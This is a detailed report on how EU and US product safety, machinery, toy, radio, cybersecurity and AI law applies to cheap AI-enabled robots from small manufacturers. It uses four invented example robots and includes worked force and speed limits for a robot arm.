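# Product safety law for low-cost AI-enabled robots from small manufacturers

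## Cheap connected robots and the laws they must meet

Product safety law covers what a company must do before it sells a product, what it must do when the product turns out to be dangerous, and who pays for injuries. Several laws apply at once to low-cost robots that use artificial intelligence (AI). The European Union, for example, regulates a household robot with a moving arm, a camera and a Wi-Fi radio under separate laws for machines, networked computers and consumer goods. The United States requires less before sale and relies more on hazard reports and lawsuits afterwards. As of December 2026, the EU is partway through introducing new rules on liability, machinery, cybersecurity and AI, which take effect in stages up to August 2028.

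### The robots on sale

Robot vacuums are by far the largest group. The market research firm IDC, in *Global Home Cleaning Robot Market 2025* (2026), counted 32.72 million home cleaning robots shipped worldwide in 2025, nearly three-quarters of them vacuums. The rest mow lawns, wash windows or clean pools. In the second quarter of 2026, vacuum makers shipped 7.885 million units worth $3.89 billion, or a little under $500 each, according to IDC figures reported on a Korean news site by 박 (2026) in *로보락, 글로벌 로봇청소기 1위…점유율 23.7%*. Five brands (Roborock, Dreame, Ecovacs, Xiaomi and Mova) accounted for 75 percent of the units and 82 percent of the sales value. All the other makers together sold about two million vacuums that quarter, at roughly $355 each, compared with about $540 for the big five. Smaller brands seem to compete mainly on price. Germany was China's largest export destination for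 robot vacuums in the first quarter of 2026, according to the trade magazine China Appliance, so much of this trade falls under EU law.

Walking robots sell in far smaller numbers. Unitree, a prominent maker founded in Hangzhou in 2016, sold 33,294 robot dogs and 5,632 humanoids between 2023 and 2025, according to prospectus figures in China Daily's *Unitree IPO draws spotlight to China's fast-growing humanoid robot sector* (2026). Most of the dogs went to research, education and consumer buyers, as Jiemian's *Unitree says 2025 humanoid robot shipments topped 5,500, beating forecasts* noted. Unitree (2026) reported delivering more than 5,500 humanoids in 2025 alone, so nearly all of its humanoid sales are recent.

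Humanoids priced at a few thousand euros are newer still. Unitree announced its 25 kg R1 at $5,900 (Robotics 24/7, *VIDEOS*) and began shipping it in late 2025 at $4,900, according to a litigator's article on the legal news site Mondaq. A rival home humanoid, 1X's NEO, is priced at $20,000 or $499 a month, according to the same article. Before the R1 shipped, Unitree's humanoids sold for far more, averaging 167,600 yuan (more than $20,000) over the first three quarters of 2025, according to CnTechPost's *Unitree plans $610 million China IPO amid humanoid robot boom* (2026).

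Talking toys and desktop kits are the cheapest products in the range. A talking toy has a microphone, a loudspeaker and a Wi-Fi chip in a plush or plastic body, and it sends the child's speech to a language model on a remote server. Some cost less than a hundred euros. Desktop kits are small robots that hobbyists and school classes assemble and program, and they usually cost somewhat more.

### Why small makers are different

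Unitree had revenue of about 1.7 billion yuan in 2025 (Global Times, *Unitree Robotics kicks off STAR market IPO pricing*, 2026), so it can pay for test laboratories and lawyers. Many firms that make cheap robots have a handful of engineers and nobody whose main job is regulation. EU law gives these firms some relief, but they mostly have the same duties as Unitree.

Small makers also build little of the product themselves. They buy the motors, the battery and the radio module, and sometimes the whole robot. The AI usually comes from a model supplier, a company that develops an AI model and offers it for download or over the internet. A robot maker that builds the model into its own product is an integrator. The robot maker remains responsible for the parts it buys. *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2023), the European Union's Machinery Regulation, defines a manufacturer as anyone who makes a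 machine, or has one designed or made, and markets it under their own name or trademark. A firm that puts its logo on another factory's robot and sells it is therefore legally the manufacturer, and is responsible for circuit boards and software it may never have examined.

Online marketplaces remove another layer of checks. IDC observed that Chinese brands have scaled up abroad through e-commerce, and a robot shipped directly from Shenzhen to a buyer in Lyon may never pass through a shop or wholesaler that might have asked to see its paperwork.

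Many start-ups do not last as long as their legal duties assume. Even an established maker can run into trouble. iRobot, which makes the Roomba, ended up owned by the Chinese firm Picea after a planned sale to Amazon fell through, as Eunice Xu reported in the South China Morning Post. The EU's new product liability rules, *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024), generally give an injured person up to ten years to bring a claim. The directive's provision for victims of makers that are insolvent or no longer exist is weak, because member states may use or set up compensation schemes but do not have to.

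### Four invented robots

From here on, this report uses four invented robots from invented manufacturers as examples. Their specifications are close to those of real products.

The main example is the home helper. It weighs 12 kg, moves on wheels and has a camera, microphones, Wi-Fi and one small arm for picking things up. Its AI is a hosted model that runs on another firm's servers. The robot sends sound and images to these servers, and they return a reply or an instruction. A 15-person company in Shenzhen makes 2,000 of the robots a year and sells them for 900 euros each. The company's annual sales are therefore at most 1.8 million euros, roughly a hundredth of Unitree's.

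The floor cleaner is an ordinary robot vacuum. The talking toy is for six-year-olds, weighs 1.2 kg and costs 90 euros. Its small parts, its battery and what it says to the child are greater hazards than its motors. The small humanoid costs about 5,500 euros and weighs 35 kg, about 10 kg more than the R1. It stands on two legs and can fall on someone.

### How EU product law works

For most technical products, EU law sets the results a product must achieve, called *essential requirements*, and leaves the engineering to the manufacturer. A machinery manufacturer starts with a risk assessment. It defines how people will use the machine, including predictable misuse, then lists the hazards and estimates how likely and how severe an injury would be. It must then design the hazards out or, where that is impossible, reduce the risk. For the home helper, the hazards would include a child's finger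 getting caught in the gripper, but the regulation sets no numerical limit on how hard the gripper may squeeze.

A harmonised standard is a European technical standard that the European Commission has cited in the EU's Official Journal. A product that follows one is presumed to meet the legal requirements the standard covers. Manufacturers may take another route, but they must then prove that their product meets those requirements. New editions of ISO 10218, the main standard for industrial robots, came out in 2025, but the Official Journal still did not list them in mid-2026, as the law firm CMS pointed out in *Physical AI*. A company that followed them therefore had sound engineering advice but no presumption of conformity.

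Next comes *conformity assessment*, the procedure by which the manufacturer shows that the product meets the law. In most cases the manufacturer does this alone. For some categories it must bring in a *notified body*, an independent organisation that an EU state has designated to assess products. The Machinery Regulation has a short list of such categories, which includes vehicle lifts and also safety components whose behaviour evolves through machine learning. (A safety component is a part that serves a safety function and whose failure would endanger people.)

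The manufacturer then signs a declaration of conformity and puts the CE marking on the product. The marking is the manufacturer's own statement that the product meets every EU law that requires the marking, though buyers often mistake it for an official seal of approval. It is quite possible that nobody outside the company will have examined the home helper before the first customer receives it.

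Official checks mostly happen after sale. Each member state has market surveillance authorities, which inspect products and can order a fix, a withdrawal from shops or a recall from users. Even when the only fault is a missing CE marking or an incomplete technical file, the authority must tell the company to correct it, and if the fault persists, the authority must restrict or ban sales or have the product withdrawn or recalled. It must also order action if it finds that a machine poses a real danger despite meeting all the requirements. Under the Cyber Resilience Act, which the European Union adopted in 2024 to make connected products more secure, authorities must run coordinated sweeps of particular product types, and inspectors may buy the goods under a false identity.

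These duties fall on *economic operators*, a term that covers the manufacturer, its authorised representative in the EU, the importer, the distributor and, under some laws, the fulfilment provider that stores and ships the goods. The version of the law they must follow depends on when each individual unit, rather than the model, is *placed on the market*, meaning first supplied in the EU. Two identical home helper robots from the same production run can therefore fall under different rules if one reaches an EU distributor on 19 January 2027 and the other a day later.

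### How the United States differs

American law has no counterpart to the CE marking. A company can sell most consumer products without showing an authority anything beforehand. Two of the exceptions affect the example robots. Children's products such as the talking toy need tests by an independent laboratory, and most devices with radios need equipment authorisation from the Federal Communications Commission (FCC). New foreign-made mobile robots can no longer obtain that authorisation.

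For everything else, a company's main duty is to tell the Consumer Product Safety Commission (CPSC), the federal agency for consumer goods, when it learns of a defect that could seriously hurt people. The CPSC can then press for a recall. The US has even less of a general framework for cybersecurity. The law firm Faegre Drinker, in *September 2026 EU Compliance Deadlines for Connected Product Manufacturers* (2026), found no direct US equivalent to the EU's combination of security duties and user rights to device data.

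Lawsuits cover much of what regulation does not. The Mondaq article describes three kinds of product defect that an injured person can claim. If every unit of the home helper grips too hard, the claim is for a design defect. If one unit left the factory with a badly soldered force sensor, it is for a manufacturing defect. If the robot cannot reliably tell a toddler's hand from a toy and the manual doesn't say so, it is for failure to warn. The article considers failure to warn the most promising claim against today's robots and cites NEO, which operates on its own only 60 to 70 percent of the time. The rest of the time, a human operator steers it remotely and can see into the buyer's home.

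The same author writes that no coherent US framework governs home humanoids, partly because a robot that learns continuously has no fixed design for a court to examine. This is fair for rules written specifically for humanoids, but general consumer safety law still applies to them. The worry about learning is also weaker for cheap robots. A hosted model like the home helper's normally changes when its supplier releases a new version, so a court can ask which version was running on the day of the accident, although a 15-person firm may not have kept a record of it.

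### The laws and their dates

The main laws are these, with the dates as they stand in December 2026. Not every law covers every robot.

| Law | What it protects against | Dates |
|---|---|---|
| EU General Product Safety Regulation | Unsafe consumer goods, where no more specific law deals with the risk | Applies since 13 December 2024 |
| EU Toy Safety Directive | Toys that injure or poison children | Already applies |
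| EU Radio Equipment Directive | Unsafe or interfering radio devices | Already applies |
| EU Machinery Regulation | Injury from machines | 20 January 2027; the older Machinery Directive applies until 19 January |
| EU Cyber Resilience Act | Hardware and software that attackers can exploit | 11 September 2026 for reporting; 11 December 2027 in full |
| EU AI Act, as amended in 2026 | Harm from AI to health, safety and fundamental rights | 2 February 2025 for the first bans; 2 August 2026 for transparency; 2 December 2027 for stand-alone high-risk AI; 2 August 2028 for high-risk AI in products |
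| EU Data Act | Makers keeping users from the data their devices produce | 12 September 2025; design duties from 12 September 2026 |
| EU Product Liability Directive | Injury, property damage and data loss without compensation | Products placed on the market from 9 December 2026 |
| US Consumer Product Safety Act | Unsafe consumer products | In force since 1972 |
| US equipment authorisation (FCC) | Radio interference and national security risks | In force |

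Several of these dates have changed, so some sources give older ones. The European Union's *Corrigendum to Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2023) moved the Machinery Regulation's date from 14 January 2027 to 20 January. The liability directive originally covered products placed on the market "after 9 December 2026". In May, the European Union's *Corrigendum to Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2026) moved that start one day earlier. The largest change was to the duties for high-risk AI in products, which the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), in force since 27 July, postponed from August 2027 to August 2028. Osborne Clarke's *The regulation of consumer robotics* (2026), a careful overview from March, gives all three old dates, though it warned that the AI deadline might be delayed. The postponement of the AI duties did not affect the AI Act's transparency duties, as the law firm COBALT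 stressed.

The July amendment also placed safety-related AI in machinery under the Machinery Regulation. The law firm Heuking's *Digital Compliance in Mechanical Engineering* (2026) explains that the Commission must add requirements to that regulation that match the AI rules and apply by 2 August 2028.

EU law eases some duties for small firms. With 15 staff and sales below 10 million euros, the home helper's maker counts as a small enterprise, provided that it is not backed by a larger company. The Data Act's design duty therefore generally does not apply to it. It must still report attacks on its robots under the Cyber Resilience Act, but authorities may not fine it for missing the first deadline, 24 hours after it learns of the attack. Fines for other breaches of the Act's core duties can reach 15 million euros or 2.5 percent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. For this company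 the maximum is 15 million euros, more than eight years of sales. Authorities must take a firm's size into account, so a fine near the maximum is unlikely.

Assuming the home helper counts as machinery, the rules it must meet depend on when each unit reaches the EU market. A unit that arrives on 5 December 2026 falls under the old machinery and liability rules, though the duty to report attacks already covers it. One that arrives in February 2027 must meet the Machinery Regulation, and its maker faces the new liability rules. Manufacturers have no grace period in which they can choose between the old and new machinery law, as the German accident insurers' federation (DGUV) points out in *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230*. From 11 December 2027, new units must also meet all the cybersecurity requirements, but older ones must do so only after a *substantial modification*, a change after sale large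 enough that the law treats the product as new. From August 2028, the new AI requirements for machinery also apply if the AI performs a safety function, such as stopping the arm when a child comes near.

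## Deciding which product laws apply to a robot

The product laws that apply to the home helper depend on what the robot does and who is likely to use it, not on the maker's choice. The maker needs to identify these laws before it starts its risk assessment, and it can do so by working through four questions in order.

1. Is the robot a toy, designed or intended for play by children under 14?
2. If not, is it machinery?
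3. If so, does the Machinery Regulation exclude it as a household appliance that falls under the Low Voltage Directive or the Radio Equipment Directive?
4. Which risks and duties are left to the General Product Safety Regulation?

The Radio Equipment Directive applies whatever the answers, because all four example robots use Wi-Fi. For products with a built-in radio, it replaces the Low Voltage Directive, the EU's safety law for equipment running at 50 to 1,000 volts AC or 75 to 1,500 volts DC, according to *Applicability of the Radio Equipment Directive* (2020) by the British trade association GAMBICA. Under the European Commission's *RED Guide*, the maker of a Wi-Fi module has to assess only the risks it can identify before the module goes into another product. The robot maker must assess the rest, even if it buys an approved module.

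### Toys

The Toy Safety Directive of 2009 remains the law for toys until 31 July 2030. Its replacement, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2025/2509* (2025), keeps the basic definition. A product can be a toy even if play is only one of its purposes, so a robot that teaches spelling and also plays games may qualify. According to the regulation's preamble, play value depends on the use the manufacturer had in mind or the use a parent or supervisor could reasonably foresee. (US law has its own test for children's products, with an age limit of 12.)

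The talking toy is an easy case. Its motors make it fit the definition of machinery, but the Machinery Regulation does not apply to risks covered by a more specific EU law. Toy law covers mechanical, electrical, chemical and fire hazards, leaving almost no risks for the machinery rules to cover. In its guide to the old Machinery Directive, the European Commission likewise treats hoverboards as machinery unless the toy directive covers them.

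Toy law is weaker on what a toy says to a child. The 2025 regulation has no specific safety requirements for AI and refers makers to the AI Act and the Cyber Resilience Act. The Cyber Resilience Act has a stricter assessment route for connected toys that speak or film. Under the toy regulation, makers of connected toys should consider risks to mental health where appropriate, but only toys placed on the market from August 2030 have to comply.

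Classroom robots are harder to classify. Under the 2009 directive, products for supervised teaching in schools, such as science equipment, are not toys. Toy law could therefore apply to a desktop robot kit when a shop sells it as a present for a ten-year-old, but not when a school supplier sells it for lessons. The Commission will be able to decide such questions for whole product categories, though normally not before 12 June 2027, according to the consultancy Compliance & Risks.

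### Machinery and the household appliance exclusion

Article 3 of the EU Machinery Regulation defines machinery broadly, as an assembly of linked parts, at least one of which moves, joined together "for a specific application" and with a drive system other than direct human or animal effort. Washing machines and robot vacuums both fit this definition.

Article 2(2)(p) excludes several groups of electrical products from machinery law, including household appliances for domestic use, information technology equipment, and audio and video equipment. It excludes these products only "insofar as they fall within the scope of" the Low Voltage Directive or the Radio Equipment Directive. Any robot with Wi-Fi falls under the Radio Equipment Directive, so it is excluded if it belongs to one of the groups. A welding robot with Wi-Fi belongs to none of them, so it has to meet both machinery and radio law.

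The regulation does not define "household appliance". The best explanation is still the Commission's guide to the old directive, which used the same term. In it, the Commission describes household appliances as equipment for "housekeeping functions such as washing, cleaning, heating, cooling, cooking, etc." and lists vacuum cleaners, dishwashers, hair dryers and shavers as examples. Gardening machinery and power tools for home repairs remain machinery, even when a private person uses them.

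This is why a robot vacuum and a robot lawn mower fall under different laws, although both are battery-powered vehicles that cover an area without supervision. The vacuum is used for cleaning, so the exclusion applies and its main safety law is the Radio Equipment Directive. The mower is used for gardening, so it must also meet machinery law. *Robotic Mowers*, a compliance guide from the garden machinery federation EGMF, lists both the Machinery Directive and the Radio Equipment Directive for mowers. A standard's title does not settle which law applies. The European standard for robot mowers belongs to a series called "Safety of household and similar appliances", yet the Albanian standards body DPS links it to the Machinery Directive in its catalogue entry *SSH EN 50636-2-107:2015/A3:2021* (2021).

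The floor cleaner is therefore outside the Machinery Regulation, as long as its maker sells it for homes. If the company advertises the same robot to hotels, those units are no longer for domestic use and count as machinery. On the wording of the exclusion, the robot would also be machinery if it had no Wi-Fi or other radio. It would then be outside the Radio Equipment Directive, and a vacuum that runs on a battery of about 15 volts is already below the Low Voltage Directive's limits.

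Some advice for manufacturers skips this step. Osborne Clarke's overview counts domestic cleaning devices as consumer robots, then sets out the Machinery Regulation's requirements for consumer robots without mentioning the exclusion. A robot vacuum maker that relied on the overview could do a lot of unnecessary work.

The guide is a good indication of how authorities will read the new text, but it isn't binding. The Commission is writing a new guide. By November 2026 it had released only four partial chapters, on subjects such as vibration and seat belts, and the notes on autonomous mobile machines were unfinished, according to IBF Solutions' *Guide to application of the Machinery Regulation (EU) 2023/1230*. None of the four covers scope. The Commission confirmed in April that the new guide will be "purely supportive and non-binding", according to the draft minutes of the *10th meeting of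 the Commission Expert Group on Machinery* (2026). In a discussion of seat belts at the same meeting, member states warned that courts would follow the legal text.

### What is left to the General Product Safety Regulation

The General Product Safety Regulation covers what the more specific laws do not. It applies to any item that is meant for consumers or that consumers are likely to use under reasonably foreseeable conditions, even if the maker did not intend it for them. Eduverse's *Subject matter, scope and definitions* gives the full wording.

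Suppose the home helper's language model outputs instructions for the owner to mix bleach with an acidic cleaner, which releases chlorine gas. It is doubtful that the machinery rules cover bad advice, because they deal with dangers from the machine itself, but the general regulation probably does.

Other parts of the regulation apply to all four robots, even where a specific law covers every hazard. They include the rules for online sales and marketplaces, the portal through which companies report dangerous products, and the consumer's right to a remedy after a recall.

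### Intended use, foreseeable use and labels

A manufacturer has some control over which product laws apply to its robot, because that depends partly on the robot's intended use. The Commission looks at the use the manufacturer states in its product information or declaration of conformity, but says this statement "must accurately reflect the foreseeable use of the product". The design, advertising and manual therefore have to agree with one another.

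Under the Machinery Regulation, a robot must be safe in its intended use and under conditions that can reasonably be foreseen. These include foreseeable misuse, which means use against the instructions that results from predictable human behaviour. A child sitting on the floor cleaner is an obvious example. An owner removing the home helper's force sensor to make it lift more is much less predictable. If the home helper's manual tells owners to keep children away from the arm, but the video on the sales page shows a toddler handing it a building block, an authority could easily find that use around toddlers was foreseeable, and the maker would have to design for it.

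A "not a toy" label doesn't by itself exempt a robot from toy law. Under the 2025 toy regulation, a toy's age group depends on what a parent could reasonably assume from its functions, dimensions and characteristics. If the maker of a talking toy renamed it a "desk companion for adults" but kept the child's voice and cartoon face, it would still be a toy. The regulation also bars makers from using certain standard warnings that conflict with a toy's foreseeable use, so a company can't avoid the rules for toddlers' toys by marking a soft rattle as unsuitable for children under three.

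The reverse mistake is easier to make. If the home helper's maker adds a hide-and-seek mode and advertises the robot as a playmate, authorities have a reason to treat a 12 kg robot with a gripper as a toy. The robot would then have to meet toy rules on chemicals and small parts that the maker never designed for.

Labelling a robot "for research only" is a weak defence if it is on general sale. The Machinery Regulation excludes machinery specially designed and constructed for research and for temporary use in laboratories. The Commission interprets this as covering equipment built for particular research projects and taken out of use when they end. A mass-produced humanoid that anyone can order meets neither condition. Labelling it "for professional use only" also gives the maker little protection. If non-professionals can foreseeably use a machine, its maker must supply the essential safety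 information on paper, even if the maker never meant to sell to them.

### The home helper

The home helper is not a toy, as long as its maker does not advertise it as a playmate. It has a motorised arm and wheels, so it fits the definition of machinery. It is harder to decide whether it is a household appliance.

The argument for applying the exclusion is that tidying up is housekeeping. The Commission's list of functions ends in "etc.", so it can include others. Private people will also use the robot at home. The preamble to the Machinery Regulation gives washing machines with Wi-Fi as an example of products the legislators wanted to exclude, and the robot is arguably another connected appliance that saves its owner some work.

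One argument against this exclusion is that each item on the list is a defined household task, whereas the home helper picks up and carries whatever its owner names. Home use alone is not enough, or power tools and electric beds would be excluded too. The same preamble mentions learning, mobility and work in unstructured environments among the developments in machinery that raised new safety questions, and the home helper fits that description fairly well. EU courts also tend to read exceptions narrowly. The Commission does not extend the separate exclusion for information technology equipment to electronics built into a machine, so the home helper's cameras and microphones are unlikely to qualify it. A desktop robot that only turns its head and talks would be more likely to qualify.

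The argument that the home helper is machinery seems stronger, though nobody can be sure until the new guide or a court deals with a similar robot.

If the robot is machinery, its maker must meet the Machinery Regulation's detailed requirements on moving parts and control systems from 20 January 2027. These include protecting safety functions against tampering, which will be required almost 11 months before the Cyber Resilience Act applies in full. According to EUROGIP's *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* (2026), the maker should need only one conformity assessment for the machine and its AI safety component, because the AI requirements for machinery will be part of the same regulation. If the robot is an appliance, it must instead meet the Radio Equipment Directive's short, general safety requirement, and the AI Act's own high-risk test applies.

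Wrongly treating a robot as an appliance has worse consequences than wrongly treating it as machinery. A maker that wrongly treats its robot as machinery has done extra safety work and cited the wrong law in its declaration. If it wrongly treats the robot as an appliance, it has no machinery risk assessment and no valid declaration. Authorities can stop sales, and under the new liability rules a court will presume that a product is defective if it breaches mandatory safety requirements. For a company with 15 employees, the machinery route is safer even if its lawyers think the appliance reading has a fair chance of being right. The rest of this report treats the home helper as machinery.

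### The small humanoid

The small humanoid is too heavy and expensive for many parents to see it as a toy. Whether it could count as a household appliance depends mostly on how its maker sells it. If the advertising shows the robot washing dishes and wiping tables, the maker can point to those functions in the Commission's list. On paper, that argument is stronger than the one for the home helper.

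The stated use must also match what buyers will do with the robot. Most early buyers of a robot like this will probably be developers, universities and hobbyists who want to program it and watch it walk. The household exclusion would not cover a robot sold for use in a university, so the maker would have to defend two classifications for identical hardware or give up the household claim.

The robot is much more likely to count as machinery than as an appliance. If it were an appliance, the main rule for a robot this heavy would be a general requirement to protect people's health and safety. The machinery rules add specific requirements on stability and on machines that move about.

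### Kits, developer editions and open designs

Machinery law places fewer duties on makers of *partly completed machinery*, meaning assemblies that cannot perform a specific application by themselves and are only meant to go into other machinery. Many industrial robot arms fall into this category until someone fits a tool and assigns them a specific task. The maker supplies assembly instructions and a declaration of incorporation instead of a declaration of conformity.

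A developer edition of the small humanoid would not fit the category of partly completed machinery well. It already has hands and a controller, and buyers will use it without building it into another machine. Leaving out the software doesn't help, because a machine that lacks only the software for its maker's intended application is still machinery. Nor may a company leave off the finger guards and call the robot partly completed, because in the Commission's view a working machine without its protective parts must not go on sale at all. The category is also about to become less attractive to manufacturers. Under the old directive, makers of partly completed machinery only had to declare which essential requirements they had met, but the new regulation requires them to meet all the relevant ones.

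Radio law is just as strict about developer hardware. The Radio Equipment Directive exempts custom-built evaluation kits only if the maker builds them for a specific customer or joint research project and professionals use them solely at research and development facilities. A board that a company sells in the same form to every laboratory does not qualify.

A company that sells a self-assembly kit is responsible for the radio compliance of the finished robot if the buyer follows the instructions. Someone who builds the kit differently and then sells the result becomes the manufacturer. For machinery, the Commission accepts that the buyer can fit some missing parts if the instructions ensure that the finished machine is safe.

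A person who only publishes open-source plans for a robot does not supply a machine, so the duties of a machinery manufacturer fall on whoever builds it. The Machinery Regulation also counts anyone who makes a machine and puts it into service for their own use as a manufacturer, with the same duties. In theory, a hobbyist who builds a home helper from downloaded plans needs a technical file before switching it on. Radio law is less strict because equipment that someone builds for their own use does not count as placed on the market. A shop that sells the parts as a set under its own name is an ordinary manufacturer under both laws.

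### Units sold before and after a start date

The date a unit is placed on the market can change both its classification and the requirements it must meet. The European Union's old Machinery Directive excludes household appliances only insofar as the low-voltage rules cover them, and this exclusion does not mention radio equipment. Read literally, it leaves a Wi-Fi robot vacuum within the directive's scope. The new wording, which applies from 20 January 2027, clearly excludes the vacuum. The manufacturer may therefore need a different declaration of conformity for units placed on the market from that date, even if the robot is unchanged.

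Toys have a longer transition period. According to Eduverse's *Toy Safety Regulation (Regulation (EU) 2025/2509)*, the talking toy can enter the market under the 2009 directive until 31 July 2030, and shops may keep selling those units afterwards. Importers may not realise that a used humanoid from outside the EU counts as new to the market when a company imports it for sale, so it must meet the law in force on that day, whatever its age.

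### Results for the four robots

The table lists the main safety law that applies to each robot from 20 January 2027. The Radio Equipment Directive and the remaining parts of the General Product Safety Regulation also apply to every robot in the table.

| Robot | Toy? | Excluded as a household appliance? | Main safety law | What could change the answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Talking toy | Yes | Does not arise, because toy law covers the risks | Toy Safety Directive | A real redesign for adults; a new label would not be enough |
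| Floor cleaner | No | Yes | Radio Equipment Directive | Selling it for hotels or offices, or removing the radio |
| Home helper | No | Probably not | Machinery Regulation | New Commission guidance or a court ruling; advertising it as a playmate |
| Small humanoid | No | Very unlikely | Machinery Regulation | Selling it only for household chores in private homes |

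## Making the robot physically safe and proving it

From 20 January 2027 the home helper's maker must build the robot to meet the essential health and safety requirements in Annex III of the Machinery Regulation, and must keep evidence that it did. Chapter 1 applies to every machine, chapter 3 to machines that travel and chapter 4 to machines that lift. Raising a cup from the floor to a table fits the literal definition of lifting, so the maker should also read chapter 4 and note in its file why little of it matters for a half-kilogram load.

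### Risk assessment and design changes

The maker first sets the robot's limits, such as flat indoor floors, objects up to 500 grams, and homes with children and pets. The maker then identifies the hazards, which for the home helper include fingers caught in the gripper, the arm hitting a face, the robot tipping down a stair, a dropped mug of hot tea, and a battery fire.

Annex III requires the maker to reduce risk through design first, then use guards and sensors for the risk that remains, and use warnings only for what is left after that. The maker therefore can't rely on a sticker about keeping children away if it could have given the gripper a weaker motor. To reduce the risk of the robot falling down stairs, the maker would put the battery low in the body, make the arm fold before the robot drives, and add a downward-facing sensor that stops the wheels at an edge. The manual would then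 warn about any remaining risk on stairs.

The gears inside the arm need a guard that opens only with a tool, and its screws must stay attached when someone takes it off. The gripper's fingers can't go behind a cover because they have to grip objects. The regulation forbids contact with moving parts only if it could lead to accidents, so the maker has to show that being touched or squeezed by this arm is harmless.

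### The arm in numbers

The best-known published limits on contact force and pressure are in ISO/TS 15066, a 2016 technical specification covering people who work beside industrial robots. It allows a clamping force of up to 140 newtons (N) on hands and fingers, and twice that in a brief impact. Its pressure limits for the hand range from 190 to 300 N per square centimetre, depending on the spot. The force limit for the face is 65 N, with no extra allowance for impacts.

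Suppose the prototype's gripper closes with exactly 140 N. If a finger meets a metal edge with a contact area of 0.2 cm², the pressure is 700 N/cm², more than twice the highest limit. If the motor can deliver only 30 N, the pressure falls to 150 N/cm². The weaker gripper can still hold a half-kilogram object, which weighs about 5 N. With rubber pads that have a friction coefficient of 0.5, its two fingers can hold 2 × 0.5 × 30 = 30 N.

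For a moving arm, the specification treats the body part as a spring of stiffness *k*. The highest permissible speed is *v* = *F* / √(*μk*), where *F* is the force limit and *μ* combines the masses of the robot and the body part: 1/*μ* = 1/*m*(robot) + 1/*m*(body). The value of *m*(robot) is the load plus half the mass of the arm's moving parts, so it is 1.25 kg for an arm with 1.5 kg of moving parts carrying 0.5 kg. The specification uses a mass of 0.6 kg for a hand and 4.4 kg for a head, and a stiffness of 75 N per millimetre for both the hand and the face.

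| Body part | Force limit | Combined mass *μ* | Highest speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hand, brief impact | 280 N | 0.41 kg | 1.6 m/s |
| Face | 65 N | 0.97 kg | 0.24 m/s |

A toddler sitting on the floor has their face at the height of the arm, so the lower speed limit applies. Covering the arm with foam of 10 N/mm stiffness raises the calculated limit to about 0.7 m/s, provided the foam is thick enough to compress by 6.5 mm without bottoming out.

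These numbers are only a starting point. The limits come from research on adults, and under the specification, designers should prevent any contact with the head. A maker selling to families should stay well below the calculated speed, then measure the real forces with a gauge and keep the results.

### Control systems and lost connections

The control system has to keep the robot within those limits when something goes wrong. Under Annex III, hardware faults, errors in the control logic, foreseeable human mistakes and deliberate attacks must not lead to a hazardous situation. If the language model commands a fast sweep of the arm that would exceed the limits, another part of the robot must block it.

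A separate requirement covers lost connections, and it is directly relevant to a robot whose AI runs on another firm's servers. If the Wi-Fi fails while the home helper is carrying a mug, the robot must not drop it, and its stop function must still work. When the connection returns, an old instruction must not make the arm start unexpectedly. The home helper therefore needs enough onboard software to stop, keep its grip and wait.

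Annex III has further rules for machines with "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour or logic" that operate with varying levels of autonomy. The maker must assess the risks of any changes in the robot's behaviour that are foreseeable at the time of sale. The robot must stay within its defined task and movement space, and it must be possible to correct it at all times. The risk assessment sets the limits of the robot's safety functions, and neither the robot nor its user may change those limits in a way that could create a hazard, even while the robot is learning. For example, a home robot that learns where its owner keeps the cups must not also learn to exceed its speed limit around people.

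The robot must be able to log interventions and the versions of safety software uploaded after sale, and the log must cover five years from each upload. If the robot has self-evolving behaviour, its software-based safety systems must also record data on their safety decisions, which must be kept for one year. Storing this data is inexpensive, since a 100-byte record made ten times a second for three hours a day comes to about 4 gigabytes a year. Both records are only for demonstrating conformity when an authority makes a reasoned request.

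### Moving around the home

An autonomous mobile machine must either work inside an enclosed zone or detect people, domestic animals and other obstacles that could lead to harm. The home helper needs detection because fencing off a living room is impractical. A bumper and a ring of distance sensors that stop the robot for any object would be enough, so it doesn't have to distinguish a child from a chair leg.

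Chapter 3 also requires, "where relevant", a supervisory function that lets a person receive information from the machine remotely. The machine must not be able to operate when that function is inactive. Lawmakers probably had farms and building sites in mind, and it is unclear how far this applies to a small robot whose owner is in the next room. A cautious maker would build the function into its phone app. The app could then stop the robot, start it or send it to a safe position, but only while the owner can see the robot and its surroundings, directly or by camera.

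A supervisor may give only those limited orders, so steering the robot from an office falls under the rules for remote-controlled machines instead. The robot must stop by itself if the driver loses control, if it detects a safety fault, or if no validation signal arrives within a set time.

The arm needs an emergency stop that anyone can find and reach quickly, unless a stop would not reduce the risk. Separate braking requirements apply when the robot travels. The maker must also prevent collisions while the robot drives itself to its charger, which it may well do at night with nobody watching.

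### When the maker may assess the robot alone

Annex I of the European Union's regulation lists the categories of machine that need special assessment. A machine that isn't on the list goes through *internal production control*, in which the maker prepares the technical file, controls its production and declares conformity on its own responsibility. Household robots are not a listed category, but the home helper can still fall into one because of how it performs its safety functions.

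Two entries in Part A of the annex, where a notified body is always required, concern machine learning:

- Point 5 covers any safety component that has "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour using machine learning approaches ensuring safety functions".
- Point 6 covers machinery that has embedded systems of the same description, if these "have not been placed independently on the market". It applies "in respect only of those systems".

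Point 5 therefore covers a firm that sells a learning safety component separately, and point 6 covers a robot maker that builds one into its own product. Both apply only if the software is *ensuring a safety function*, meaning a function that carries out a protective measure and whose failure could increase the risk. A model that determines whether the arm must stop because a hand is near meets this condition, while one that selects which toy to tidy away first does not.

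| Design | Do points 5 and 6 catch it? | Who assesses it |
|---|---|---|
| Conventional safety controller with force limits and obstacle sensors; the AI only chooses tasks | No | The maker alone |
| Trained model that detects people and is frozen before sale | Probably not, but the wording is open to dispute | The maker alone, on the narrower reading |
| Model that detects people and keeps learning after sale | Yes | A notified body, for that system only |

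It is unclear whether a frozen model counts as "self-evolving", because the regulation doesn't define the term. The rest of the text favours the narrow reading, which excludes frozen models. Annex III links the term to an "intended evolution" over the machine's life and to hazards that the maker can foresee when it sells the machine, which makes little sense for software that never changes. However, one reason for putting a category in Part A is uncertainty about how to assess the risks of new technology, and nobody can fully predict a frozen neural network either. Its behaviour also evolved through machine learning, though before it was frozen. The narrow reading is more convincing, but a maker that relies on it should record its reasons and be ready for an authority to disagree.

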